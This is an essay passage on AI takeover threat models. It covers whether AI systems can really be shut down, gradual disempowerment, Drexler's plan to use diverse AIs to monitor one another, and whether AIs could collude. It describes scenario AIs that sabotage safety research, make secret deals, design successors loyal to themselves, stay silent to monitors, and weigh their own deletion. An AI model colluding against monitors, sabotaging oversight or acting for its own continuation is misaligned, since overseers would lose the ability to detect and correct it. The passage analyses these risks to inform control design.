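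The essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning something physically possible that nobody should expect to happen. That goes too far as a general rule. On 11 September 2001, US officials ordered more than 4,000 aircraft to land and cleared the sky within a few hours. Everyone could see the danger, one agency had the authority, and flights resumed within days. Some agencies blocked Claude just as quickly in February 2026, when they could switch to other models. The essay is persuasive about a worldwide shutdown over a disputed threat, which would have none of these advantages.

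People can give a task to an AI without losing control over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may still have an effective right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only once no realistic way to restore human influence remains.

When the Pentagon decided to remove Claude, the president could give the order, OpenAI could supply another model, and the courts could hear the dispute. By mid-2028 in *AI 2027*, people have none of these three safeguards in practice. Officials still approve major decisions but nearly always follow the AI's recommendations. The main alternative is a Chinese AI that has secretly made a deal with the American one, which also advises the institutions that would have to intervene. Gradual disempowerment could remove the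 same safeguards without any AI planning it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each step towards extinction needs its own evidence. An argument that AI could cause a terrible disaster doesn't show that everyone would die, because people live in many places and some would adapt. Both stories address this by making the AI overwhelmingly powerful before the end, so their last steps are only as plausible as the industrial growth before them.

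### Can people stop AI systems from colluding?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people could safely use many highly capable AI systems without trusting any one of them. Some would propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. A plot would succeed only if every system that noticed it kept quiet. Developers could make that unlikely by giving the systems different training and competing tasks, rewarding them for exposing problems, and limiting what they remember and whom they can contact.

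Suppose ten systems see evidence of a plot and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If they are copies of one model that always make the same choice, it stays secret 80% of the time. Drexler's plan therefore depends on differences between systems, and using different brands of model does not guarantee them. The plan is also harder to follow when a company uses its best model for both its agents and their monitors.

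Yudkowsky had told Hanson that AIs could agree to cut people out. In 2022 he added, as a further reason, that superintelligent AIs might be able to check one another's code and so know whether a promise was reliable, which people could not do. Lifland is less certain. When AXRP asked him about three companies whose AIs were all misaligned, he said the AIs could probably cooperate, but that it would depend on how similar their goals were.

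The deal between the American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* shows how much cooperation between AIs might require. They have to design a joint successor and new chips for it, then replace their own systems while each checks that the other is doing the same. Either could cheat by hiding a data centre. These steps give people time to discover the deal, although people in the story welcome it.

AIs might also protect people's property out of self-interest. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, attributes this argument to Guive Assadi. If AIs take everything from people because people have become obsolete, they set a precedent that better AIs could later use against them. Filan added that this works only while every AI expects better ones to come along. Lifland questioned whether every AI would expect this, since intelligence has limits. An AI that expected to remain the most capable would have no reason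 to fear the precedent.

*AI 2027* also includes a case where Drexler's approach works. Agent-3, an older and weaker model, finds evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and the company's researchers report it. The committee then votes to keep using Agent-4. Later, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, helps monitor it, and reports nothing.

The Chinese AI could also have warned people about Agent-5, since it understood what was happening. But it was misaligned too, and people who believed the warning might have shut down both AIs. If people want one AI to inform on another, they may have to promise in advance not to delete the informant, and give it some reason to believe the promise.
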